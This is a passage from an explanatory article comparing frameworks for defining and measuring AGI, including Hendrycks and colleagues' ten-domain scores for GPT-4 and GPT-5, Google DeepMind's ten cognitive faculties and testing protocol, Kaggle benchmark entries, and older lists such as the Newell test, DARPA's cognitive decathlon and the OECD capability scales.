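| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adaptation |
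| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sound; most of vision; half of the combined tasks |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucinations; a third of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; spatial scanning; half of perception; a third of generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds; rhythm; musical judgment; a third of voice |
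| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Some writers give GPT-5's total as 58%, the figure in the paper's first release. In that release, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 five points for working memory in the summary table but four in the detailed table. They used four in both tables in the later version.

GPT-5's biggest gain over GPT-4 was seven points in reasoning, followed by six each in mathematics and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing because, as tested, it could not process images or sound. It also lost points in other domains for this reason, since eight of the ten working memory points and two of the four induction points require sight or hearing. Including the 20 points for vision and hearing, a text-only system loses at least 30 points, however well it thinks.

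The same overlap makes GPT-5's reasoning score hard to interpret. The induction test uses matrix puzzles, shown as pictures for two points and described in words for the other two. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did worse than most people on picture versions of such puzzles, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the same puzzles as text, which put them ahead of most people. They also describe an engineer's experiment with puzzles from ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Making the puzzles larger without changing their logic lowered the models' scores sharply. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness was probably in perception, and this evidence supports them. If they are right, GPT-5 lost some of its reasoning points because of weak visual perception.

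In other domains GPT-5 fell far short of the required scores. It hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, where the limit is 5%. It scored 59.7% on MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of a space from a few views of it, and where the required score is above 90%. The best models of the time did only slightly better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible.

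GPT-5 was not the best system in every domain, even in 2025. Khoja and Hiscott note that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less, and that the startup Sesame AI had much better voice models than the leading AI companies did. The scores are for two OpenAI models. A table of the best result in each domain might have shown higher scores, but it would have combined results from different systems, and the definition requires one system to have all the abilities.

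### Long-term memory and capability contortions

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage even though it could remember what a user had told it earlier in a conversation. It did this by rereading the conversation, which is part of the text in its context window, the amount of text a language model can take in at once. The model itself is "frozen" after training, as Khoja and Hiscott put it, so it learns nothing lasting from the conversation. The memory tests take place in a new session so that the system can't look back at the material.

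Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength in one domain to make up for a serious weakness in another. Their main example is using a very long context window in place of lasting memory. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into the window, and the model will seem to know the project. They object that this is inefficient, uses a lot of computing power, and can overload the model's attention. They also think it fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that an extra module might solve this by continually adjusting the model's weights (the numbers set during training) in response to new experiences.

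Their other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. This reduces hallucinations, but the authors argue that it hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no growing store of private experiences.

"A Definition of AGI" warns that workarounds, which it calls contortions, make a system look more general than it is, so people misjudge how close AGI is. That is a good reason to test memory separately. It doesn't show that a workaround can never be good enough, because the objections about cost and scale are about how well long contexts worked in 2025. If a later system could use its notes to do everything that a person with a good memory can do, the only objection left would be to how it remembers, and the definition is mostly about what a system can do.

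### The authors' stated limits and forecast

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive and that the knowledge tests cover only some subjects. Their examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and many of the knowledge tests use Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school students take for college credit.

The total can also mislead. In the authors' example, a system that scores 90% but gets zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that on a "flat checklist" of equally weighted domains, this amnesia lowers the score by only ten points. The authors largely concede the point. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which fits poorly with a score that adds the parts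 together.

Hendrycks and colleagues say the score does not measure economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used $100 billion in profit as a standard for AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a narrow technology like the iPhone can also earn billions. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Other dangerous or important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, such as AI that can engineer a pandemic or do all of AI research without human help.

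In October 2025 the authors thought a score of 100% was "unlikely in the next year" because of unsolved problems such as hallucination and continual learning. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to fix every gap except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

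### Is "a well-educated adult" too vague?

The phrase could describe a high school graduate who reads a lot or a professor of chemistry. *A Definition of AGI* has also changed the group it refers to. Hendrycks and colleagues described general knowledge in the first release as what is familiar to "most members of society", but changed this in the later version to what is familiar to most well-educated people.

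*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates several definitions of AGI by how clearly they settle disputes, and it gives the ten-domain definition high marks for its comparison group, the "well-educated adult." That phrase is too vague to deserve high marks, but the tasks make up for some of the vagueness. For example, one task requires fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test, which a grader can check without imagining a well-educated adult.

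The bigger problem is that the tasks use several different human standards. For speed, a system only has to match the average well-educated adult. For full marks in induction, it has to reach the 90th percentile of a human population. In science, social science and history, the suggested standard is the top score on AP exams in two subjects each, which often means doing better than about 80% of the students who take them. One memory test, which most adults, even well-educated ones, would probably fail, requires a system to recall a list of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy after two days' worth of experiences.

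One or two of the tasks are impossible for any person without equipment. A system has to generate short videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, to get full marks for visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that people generally need tools to produce complicated images, but they include the task as a rough measure of imagination.

The authors reply to the charge of vagueness that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas tested, not simply someone with a college degree. This makes the standard clearer but also much higher. The authors correctly say that they are not asking for the combined knowledge of all educated people, since a system needs only two subjects in each area. Still, very few people would do well in all of competition mathematics, AP exams, rhythm, mental rotation and two-day recall.

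The definition is usable, but the test is harder than the definition's wording suggests, so GPT-5's 57% should not be read as 57% of the way to a typical graduate. If typical graduates would score 80%, for example, GPT-5's score was about 71% of theirs. Nobody can check this until someone gives people the same tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a different ambiguity, which is whether a system has to act on its own initiative or can wait for a prompt. Most of the tasks begin with a prompt. The email test is an exception, because the system has to apply the user's preferences without a reminder, but the paper doesn't give a general rule.

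### Can other people reproduce the scores?

Two graders could reasonably give the same system different totals. There is no numerical test for whether a voice sounds natural or whether a generated image is good enough, and GPT-5 got two points for each. A strict grader who withheld all four points would give it 53% instead of 57%. Even where there are benchmarks, the grader often has to decide whether the system has memorized the answers. The authors also keep their two sets of matrix puzzles private, which prevents AI companies from training on them but means nobody else can repeat the induction test exactly.

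Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders will produce different scores. They think the descriptions and examples are clear enough for anyone to grade a system, and that readers can decide whether a grader's judgments are reasonable. They also argue that a fixed dataset would be worse, because datasets usually cover only part of the ability they are meant to measure, and a model can do well on one without having the ability. A definition based on tasks lets graders switch to better tests as they appear.

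This is a good argument for describing tasks, but it doesn't solve the reproducibility problem. The authors could have had several people grade GPT-5 independently and reported how much they disagreed, but the paper contains no such comparison. The freedom to change tests also makes it harder to track progress. If GPT-5 scores 57% on the tests of 2025 and a later model scores 75% on different ones, some of the increase may come from the change in tests.

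The objection matters more for small differences than for large ones. A gap of three points between two models could easily come from the graders. GPT-5's zero for memory storage is much more reliable, since a model that keeps nothing between sessions will fail those tests whoever grades them. Its hallucination result is also much more reliable, because the rate was more than six times the limit.

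Anyone can grade newer models without waiting for Hendrycks and colleagues, whose project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, also uses the original scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written in 2026, Todd informally guesses that GPT-5.4 would score higher in an agentic harness, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100%. The grading rules ban external tools, such as internet search, during the memory tests, but they don't specify whether a harness that saves notes between sessions counts as a tool or as part of the system. A grader who allowed the notes could therefore award up to ten points more than one who didn't.

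## How does Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties differ?

Burnell and colleagues published Google DeepMind's list in March 2026, five months after the ten-domain definition. The list also has ten entries, which they call cognitive faculties, but they do not assign points to the entries or calculate a total score, and they have not used the list to grade any system. The paper catalogues abilities in detail and gives a procedure for comparing AI systems with a group of people whose abilities have been measured.

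Burnell and colleagues are also clearer about whether saved notes count as part of a system. They want to test the system as a whole, "including any built-in tools or modules", so a harness with built-in note-taking would get credit for information it retrieved from its notes.

### The ten faculties

Eight of the faculties are meant as building blocks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are "composite" faculties that use several of the eight together. The paper's appendix breaks each faculty into narrower abilities, and the table lists some of them.

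| Faculty | What it covers | Some of its narrower abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting information from the senses | Judging depth, recognizing objects, telling speakers apart, understanding text |
| Generation | Producing outputs | Choosing words, controlling the rhythm of speech, moving a robot's limbs, using a mouse |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, staying focused over time, noticing an unexpected change |
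| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Forming concepts, learning from rewards, learning by watching others |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | General and specialist knowledge, recalling events, remembering to do something later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, induction, finding the best explanation, analogy, arithmetic |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Knowing one's limits, judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors |
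| Executive functions | Directing behavior toward goals | Planning, suppressing a habit, switching tasks, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions to problems in particular areas | Spotting patterns in unfamiliar problems, designing algorithms, intuitive physics, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding suitably | Reading facial expressions, theory of mind, cooperation, negotiation, deception |

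The list separates learning, which is acquiring knowledge, from memory, which is keeping it. A system that recalls old facts but can't update them has a learning problem, while one that learns a fact and later loses it has a memory problem. Memory also includes forgetting, because a system that never discards outdated information will have more trouble retrieving what it needs.

Generation covers only how well a system carries out an action, while other faculties cover the decision to act. For example, a robot that sensibly decides to pick up a cup but drops it has failed at generation.

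People can only take in text through a sense such as sight, while language models receive it directly as data. Burnell and colleagues treat receiving text directly as a separate kind of perception. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

### Where the list comes from

CHC theory rests mostly on correlations between people's test scores. Burnell and colleagues instead drew on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and patient studies from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science.

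The kind of evidence used affects which abilities end up on a list. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if people differ in it. Nearly every healthy adult would get full marks on a test of recognizing cups, and scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. Experimenters can still study such an ability, for example by measuring how much a distraction slows people down or by finding patients who have lost it. A study by Cohen and Squire, which Burnell and colleagues cite, found that people with amnesia could still learn and retain a new skill. That is a reason to list skill learning separately from learning facts, even if people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

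The drawback is that this method does not determine how many faculties there should be. A factor analyst can at least test whether nine factors fit the scores better than eight. Burnell and colleagues had no equivalent check, and they say they were not trying to write the definitive account of cognition. They hypothesize that these ten faculties capture the main abilities a general system needs, and they expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

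### What a system does, and how it does it

Burnell and colleagues want the list to describe what a system can do and leave open how it does it. An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), adopted "focusing on capabilities rather than mechanisms" as one of six principles for defining AGI. The main reason is that human mechanisms may have no counterpart in a machine. For instance, psychologists divide memory into short-term and long-term, but Burnell and colleagues regard this division as a fact about brains. They instead ask how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately.

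Under this approach, rereading a very long context window counts as much as lasting memory if it works equally well, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues call this substitution a contortion.

The list doesn't always follow this principle. Burnell and colleagues say that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning, which is a condition on how a system reaches its answer. If two systems solve the same unfamiliar logic puzzles equally well, we can't tell from their scores whether only one of them was reasoning. The generation faculty also includes producing internal thoughts, which Burnell and colleagues admit may be impossible to evaluate.

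Testing whole systems causes problems too. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. And if a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. Burnell and colleagues let each test's designer decide how to handle such cases, as long as the human participants get the same tools as the AI.

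In *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, a talk about their work at the data science platform Kaggle, Kang and Aaron (2026) describe how much the setup can affect scores. Kaggle published a benchmark with one AI lab, and a competing lab then reran it and got substantially better results for its own model. The competitor had used compaction, a feature that condenses earlier text so that a long task fits in the context window. Kaggle had not turned it on for any of the models, so the two sets of scores were for different systems and both could be accurate.

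### The three-stage protocol

In the first stage of the procedure, testers give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The questions should stay private, because a system that saw the answers in training would look more capable than it is. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues also want some tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and a mixture of formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score.

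Test questions are hard to keep private when the model is also private, because either the testers have to send their questions to the company or the company has to hand over its model. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a possible solution, which it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a leading company's proprietary model. It is testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organizations. The tests run inside a cryptographic "box" that keeps the questions from being used to improve later models.

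In the second stage, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues don't say how large the sample should be, but they want it to be broad enough to capture the full range of human ability. They leave out adults without the equivalent of a high school education because real situations often require knowledge that people develop at school. This standard is lower than the "well-educated adult" of the 2025 definition, but clearer, because testers can ask whether someone finished high school.

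The third stage is the cognitive profile, which shows the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. To draw one, testers first have to combine the results of many tasks into a single score per faculty. The paper does not specify a method. Averaging is the simplest, but the authors think that item response theory, which accounts for each question's difficulty, could give more reliable results.

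Every score should also come with an estimate of its uncertainty. A score can mislead because the tasks are badly written, because they measure something other than the intended faculty, or because a model gives different answers each time. Inconsistent answers can be a large problem even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

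Burnell and colleagues profile only three imaginary systems in their paper. They could not profile real ones because many of the tests did not exist. They found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the useful benchmarks were also public, so models might have trained on them.

### The Kaggle competition

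Burnell and colleagues launched a competition on Kaggle, which Google owns, to fill those four gaps and a fifth, executive functions. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16, 2026, to design tests. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each of the five tracks and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. According to one entrant, in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the competition was premised on the complaint that existing general benchmarks "conflate recall with reasoning".

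*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of Turn Bench's two creators, describes a benchmark that won a prize in the executive functions track. Turn Bench is a collection of simple turn-based games in which conditions change partway through. In one set, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and kept building even after writing that this was "a critical mistake".

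In the other set, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. A model called Qwen3-30B found an ideal matchup on its third turn but used up turns rechecking worse ones. It committed to a choice around turn 13, when the game reversed which creatures were effective, and then did not look for a better matchup.

These are good examples of weak executive functions, because the games need little knowledge and the models had the information they needed to do better. The human comparison falls far short of the protocol, though, with only five people, all of whom found the creature battles easy. The winner also doubts that Turn Bench predicts performance on real work, since the games don't closely resemble it and the scores have not been shown to hold up when the prompts change.

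GAUGE, a test by Eros GenAI of whether models recognize their own uncertainty, won one of the four grand prizes, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. That opinion piece is mainly about another grand prize winner, which commenters on the forum Hacker News accused of being AI-generated. The accusation, even if true, wouldn't settle whether the test was good. Kang and Aaron say that judging creativity and innovation still takes human experts, and that getting those experts to agree takes additional work.

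Several people built tests of metacognition, and their results are hard to combine. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in that track, tested seven models on 100 items each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.53. Without human results on the same items, nobody can tell whether most people would score higher than 0.58. Oliveira's *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), another test on Kaggle, divides the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy into five parts, but Oliveira warns that it is not a validated scale of metacognition.

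In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne come closer to what the protocol specifies, but only for one faculty. They gave seven metacognitive tasks to 12 leading models and 460 people. The models' accuracy did not predict their metacognitive ability, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors. Most models gave usable estimates of their confidence but didn't act on them. Only one combined good estimates with sensible bets on its own answers. People also failed to act on what they knew, because they were too afraid of losses, while the models were overconfident. People were clearly better than the models only at noticing when a question needed clarification.

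The competition also conflicts with the protocol. Kang says open-source results are part of the intended outcome, so that others can learn from the entries. But once the questions are public, they are no longer held out, and testers would need to write new ones in the same style.

### The two lists side by side

Google DeepMind's list includes most of what Hendrycks and colleagues test, but often in a different category. Neither paper maps one list to the other, so the placements in this table are based on the abilities named in each.

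| Domain in the 2025 definition | Where it falls in Google DeepMind's list |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception for reading, generation for writing |
| Mathematics | Reasoning for calculation, problem solving for applying concepts, memory for facts |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning and problem solving; social cognition for theory of mind; executive functions for planning and adaptation |
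| Working memory | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory; executive functions for producing varied ideas; partly metacognition for avoiding hallucinations |
| Visual processing | Perception; problem solving for spatial reasoning; no place yet for generating images |
| Auditory processing | Perception; generation for voice |
| Speed | Outside the list, but measured for every faculty |
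| No domain of its own | Attention, metacognition, social cognition |

Hendrycks and colleagues give working memory its own domain, while Burnell and colleagues make it one of six executive functions. Despite its name, they don't class it as memory because tasks such as holding a shape in mind and rotating it also take attention and sometimes reasoning. A system that lost track of intermediate steps would lose up to a tenth of its total score under the 2025 definition. In a DeepMind profile, the same weakness would lower its score for executive functions, though good planning might partly offset the drop.

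Mathematics is much less prominent in Google DeepMind's list than in the 2025 definition, where it is worth ten of the 100 points, as much as all of vision. Burnell and colleagues divide it between faculties that also cover many other things. Planning and social ability are more prominent in their list. The 2025 definition gives one point to planning, two to theory of mind, and none to cooperating or negotiating.

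The two papers also explain hallucinations differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an invented fact as a failure to retrieve the right one. Burnell and colleagues add that the model may have failed to detect that it lacked the answer, which is a problem of metacognition. A developer could fix the retrieval failure by improving the model's recall. Fixing the metacognitive failure would require a model that can detect when its recall is unreliable, which could let it avoid hallucinating without storing any more facts.

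Speed is the clearest example of an ability that only the 2025 definition scores. Burnell and colleagues accept that it matters, since a self-driving car has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it. They leave it out because it also depends on hardware and network connections, so it isn't purely cognitive. Removing speed from the 2025 definition would raise GPT-5's score only from 57% to 60%, because the model did poorly in several other domains.

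Image generation is worth three points in the 2025 definition. Burnell and colleagues mention it as something AI systems can do and people can't, and leave it for a future version of their list. They also leave out creativity, because people disagree about whether an original piece of work is any good, but the list includes some of the abilities behind it, such as coming up with varied ideas, under other names. Burnell and colleagues want separate tests of a system's propensities, such as how willing it is to take risks, and of how it performs in the job it will do.

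### Did earlier efforts miss much of human cognition?

Burnell and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks for AGI leave out parts of human cognition and don't compare AI with people rigorously enough. They cite the 2025 definition and a 2019 paper by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, as examples of earlier proposals. Chollet set out to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, so it is unfair to criticize his proposal for not being a survey of human abilities.

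Google DeepMind's researchers are right that the 2025 definition lacks a proper human comparison, since Hendrycks and colleagues took their standards from many different sources. They are also right that it leaves out a good deal. Metacognition is the strongest example. If accuracy doesn't predict metacognition, as Petrova and colleagues found, then tests that mostly measure accuracy can't replace a test of metacognition. The argument that the definition leaves out attention is weaker. Some of its tasks clearly require attention, such as following two streams of images and sounds at once, but a low score on them could have other causes.

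Google DeepMind's list also has gaps. It leaves out speed and doesn't cover touch or smell in detail. Burnell and colleagues describe more of cognition than Hendrycks and colleagues do, but when they published, they had no adequate tests for half of their faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues had ways to test all ten of their domains, so their 2025 definition currently covers more of what can be measured.

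### Do the composite faculties count the same ability twice?

Burnell and colleagues count some abilities twice. They say that problem solving relies heavily on planning, reasoning and learning, which their list covers elsewhere. They also place fluid reasoning under problem solving, but describe it as a mixture of three kinds of reasoning that they list under reasoning.

The effect of this overlap depends on how someone combines the results. For example, a system might outperform 80% of people in every faculty except reasoning, where it outperforms only 20%, and problem solving, where its poor reasoning limits it to 30%. Its average over the ten faculties is 69. Without problem solving on the list, the average would be about 73, because the same weakness would no longer be counted twice. If the lowest score is used instead of the average, the result is 20 either way. Burnell and colleagues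 don't propose an average, which makes the overlap less serious, but a reader of the profile could still mistake one weakness for two.

Composites are still worth including because tests of the eight basic faculties would miss some failures. A system could do well on separate tests of planning, memory and reasoning but fail when it has to use them together, just as someone can know the rules of the road and how to steer but drive badly.

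The line between basic and composite faculties is also blurry. DeepMind places working memory within a basic faculty but describes it as the coordination of several other faculties. It notes that psychologists often count control of attention, and sometimes control of one's own thinking, as an executive function. It also says that knowledge of one's own abilities could be a special case of world knowledge, which would put it under memory. If Kovacs and Conway are right that executive functions contribute to nearly every mental test, any list will have some overlap.

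Testers could find out how much the composites add by giving all the tasks to a large group of people and a range of AI systems. If scores on the eight basic faculties predicted problem-solving scores almost perfectly, a separate entry for problem solving would be redundant. The answer might differ between people and machines, because a system can be trained heavily on one kind of problem without gaining the general abilities that people use to solve it.

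## What do lists made by expert panels, governments and labour researchers include?

The ten-domain definition and Google DeepMind's list were written to judge how close AI is to general intelligence. Other people have drawn up lists of abilities in order to criticize theories of the mind, plan research, predict which jobs AI will change, or decide which companies a law covers. Much of the difference between the lists comes from these purposes.

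### The Newell test

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, thought cognitive scientists had become so absorbed in narrow questions that they had lost sight of the whole mind. In 1980, and again in 1990, he published 13 criteria that a theory of the mind should meet. The psychologist John Anderson and the computer scientist Christian Lebiere, both at Carnegie Mellon University, reduced them to 12 in 2003 and called the result the Newell test. Nine describe things a mind can do:

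- learn to perform almost any task
- respond as quickly as people do
- act in ways that serve its needs
- use a vast amount of knowledge
- cope with errors and surprises
- combine different pieces of knowledge, for example by inference or analogy
- use natural language
- be aware of itself
- learn from its environment

The other three require that a mind develop as a child's does, be something that could have evolved, and work in a brain.

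Newell relied on his own judgment and spent less than two pages on the criteria each time. Anderson and Lebiere added a way of grading each criterion. For language, they suggested tests in which the system reads a passage and answers questions about it.

The last three criteria suit a theory of the human mind but not a definition of AGI, because a machine could do everything a person can do without having evolved. The test also has no criteria for vision, hearing, movement or social ability.

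Anderson and Lebiere used 12 criteria to grade two theories from "worst" to "best". The theories were ACT-R, which is their own, and classical connectionism, which models the mind with the neural networks of the 1980s. Each theory got "best" on one criterion, "better" on four, "mixed" on two, "worse" on four and "worst" on one. The theories would therefore tie under any scoring that weights the criteria equally, but they got the same grade on only four criteria.

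*Newell's list* (2004), a commentary on the test, objects that the criteria don't fully describe cognition. It treats the test as open-ended, so a poor result is simply a reason to improve the theory. That is a reasonable way to use an incomplete list in research, but it works less well for a definition of AGI, because a system could pass while lacking an ability that nobody had listed.

### The cognitive decathlon

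In the early 1990s the researcher Vere proposed a "cognitive decathlon" in which AI systems would compete on their total score across many events, so a well-rounded system could win without beating specialist systems at their own events. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later funded a version as part of its program on Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures. *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (Mueller, 2008) describes the design of this version, which has 23 tasks in six categories.

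| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Vision | Recognizing an object, judging its size, recognizing it after a rotation, recognizing an event |
| Search and navigation | Spotting a target, moving to it, visiting several targets efficiently, searching a space, learning from rewards |
| Manual control and learning | Handling objects with one hand and with two; copying movements, the use of a device, and intentions |
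| Knowledge | Recognizing things encountered before, sorting things into categories |
| Language and concepts | Learning nouns, adjectives, prepositions and two kinds of verbs |
| Simple motor control | Moving the eyes, aiming the hand |

The designers wanted a test that AI could pass within about five years, so they chose a two-year-old as the human standard. They took the skills from a standard profile of child development, in which a typical two-year-old can produce at least 50 words, kick a ball and find a hidden object. They also preferred tasks that psychologists had already studied, because these came with human results for comparison.

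At first, a system only had to do as well as the human target, but later it would also have to reproduce the broad pattern of human performance, including typical mistakes. People planning a route through many points, for example, choose routes about 5% longer than the shortest possible, and their planning time grows only in proportion to the number of points. A program that found perfect routes by checking every possibility would be more accurate but less like a person. That difference matters if the goal is to imitate the brain, as it was for DARPA, but under most definitions of AGI the better route would not count against the program.

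DARPA never funded the later phases, so nobody used the decathlon on the agents it was meant for. Mueller (2010) afterwards made many of the tests available in PEBL, a software package for psychology experiments.

Simpson and Twardy (2008), in *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, compared the tasks with a ten-ability version of CHC theory. By their count, 14 of the 23 tasks involve visual processing, only two involve fluid reasoning, and none involve reading and writing, mathematical knowledge or reaction time. They recommended adding tests to fill these gaps. A test based on two-year-olds was bound to leave out reading and mathematics, but the advice would be good for a test of general intelligence. The psychologists' list also had a gap, since none of its ten abilities covered moving the eyes or aiming the hand.

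### Fourteen areas from a workshop

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to human-level AI. Their conclusions appeared in an article by 12 of them, including Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, list 14 areas of competence:

- perception, actuation (including tool use and navigation), attention and memory
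- reasoning, planning, learning and quantitative ability
- communication, social interaction, emotion, and modeling oneself and others
- motivation, and building and creation

Each area has narrower entries, some of them rare on other lists. Perception includes smell and taste, motivation includes altruism and deferred gratification, and creation includes inventing words and organizing groups of people. Sympathy and empathy appear twice, under emotion and under modeling oneself and others.

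The researchers reviewed several psychological theories, including Gardner's intelligences and Jean Piaget's stages of childhood, but did not derive their list from any of them. They called their list intuitive and said that a precise one was "beyond the scope of current science". They also declined to put the areas in order. Some research groups start with perception and movement and others with language and logic, and a fixed order would have favored one approach.

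The list was a guide for inventing tests. Adams and colleagues worried that researchers would build a test environment first and then choose only tasks that suited it. A team whose virtual world contained nothing to pick up might never think of testing tool use. An overlong list with some repetition does little harm when it is used to remind researchers of things they would otherwise forget. The repetition would be a bigger problem in a scoring system, because someone weak in empathy would lose points twice.

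The researchers took their overall goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wrote that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for. They did not explain how competence in the 14 areas would enable machines to do those tasks. Two later proposals came closer to a scored test or a definite use. *I-athlon*, by Adams, Banavar and Campbell, suggested a series of events with scoring as automatic and objective as possible. Lassiter and Bent used five dimensions, such as autonomy and staying consistent over time, to organize their survey of AI agents.

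### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They come from a project on how AI will affect jobs and what schools should teach as a result. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the indicators' nine domains are meant to cover the full range of abilities that people use at work. They therefore include separate scales for vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence, while the ten-domain definition leaves out most physical skills.

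A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts developed the scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains why the group rated abilities instead of tasks. A modern economy has tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, too many for a policymaker to follow, and one task usually requires several abilities that AI may have to different degrees.

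Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as the retrieval that Google Search does, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

| Scale | Level | What the experts thought AI lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Sound analytical reasoning, freedom from hallucinations, learning during use |
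| Social interaction | 2 | Social perception and a sense of identity, in language models |
| Problem solving | 2 | Reliability on problems described in ordinary language |
| Creativity | 3 | In language models, results very different from existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Evaluating its own knowledge, handling unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning gradually from interaction with the world |
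| Vision | 3 | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Working in cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with many steps, reliable work with people |

The experts used good tests where they existed, but relied mostly on judgment for areas such as creativity and social interaction. The rule for reaching a level is also unclear. The overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level, while the methodology chapter says that the system can simulate all of them. Language models got a 3 for language because they met most of the description, despite having several of the weaknesses in the table, but they would have got a 2 under a stricter reading.

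All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which seems unusually even for a technology known for its uneven abilities. The OECD says this is an indirect result of how it built the scales, with past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones. The ratings don't show that AI was about as good at vision as at language, because the distance between levels can differ from one scale to another. Some scales also compare AI with an average person, and others with an expert.

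The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. The ratings would first have to be changed to describe a single system, because they now describe the best AI of any kind on each scale. The rating of 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays board games, while language models were typically at level 2. The rating for manipulation is based on robot arms in factories. Nine separate machines could therefore each reach level 5 on a different scale without any of them being generally intelligent.

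The experts also prepared a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD published in a technical report but left out of the 2025 release. Newell's criteria include self-awareness, but he admitted that its function in the mind was unclear.

These ratings are now out of date. They exclude reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which the OECD left for its next edition, planned for early 2026. The most obvious change since then is in AI's problem solving. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

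### Generality in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act needs a description of generality because it places extra legal duties on companies offering "general-purpose AI models". The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't list the tasks or mention human-level performance.

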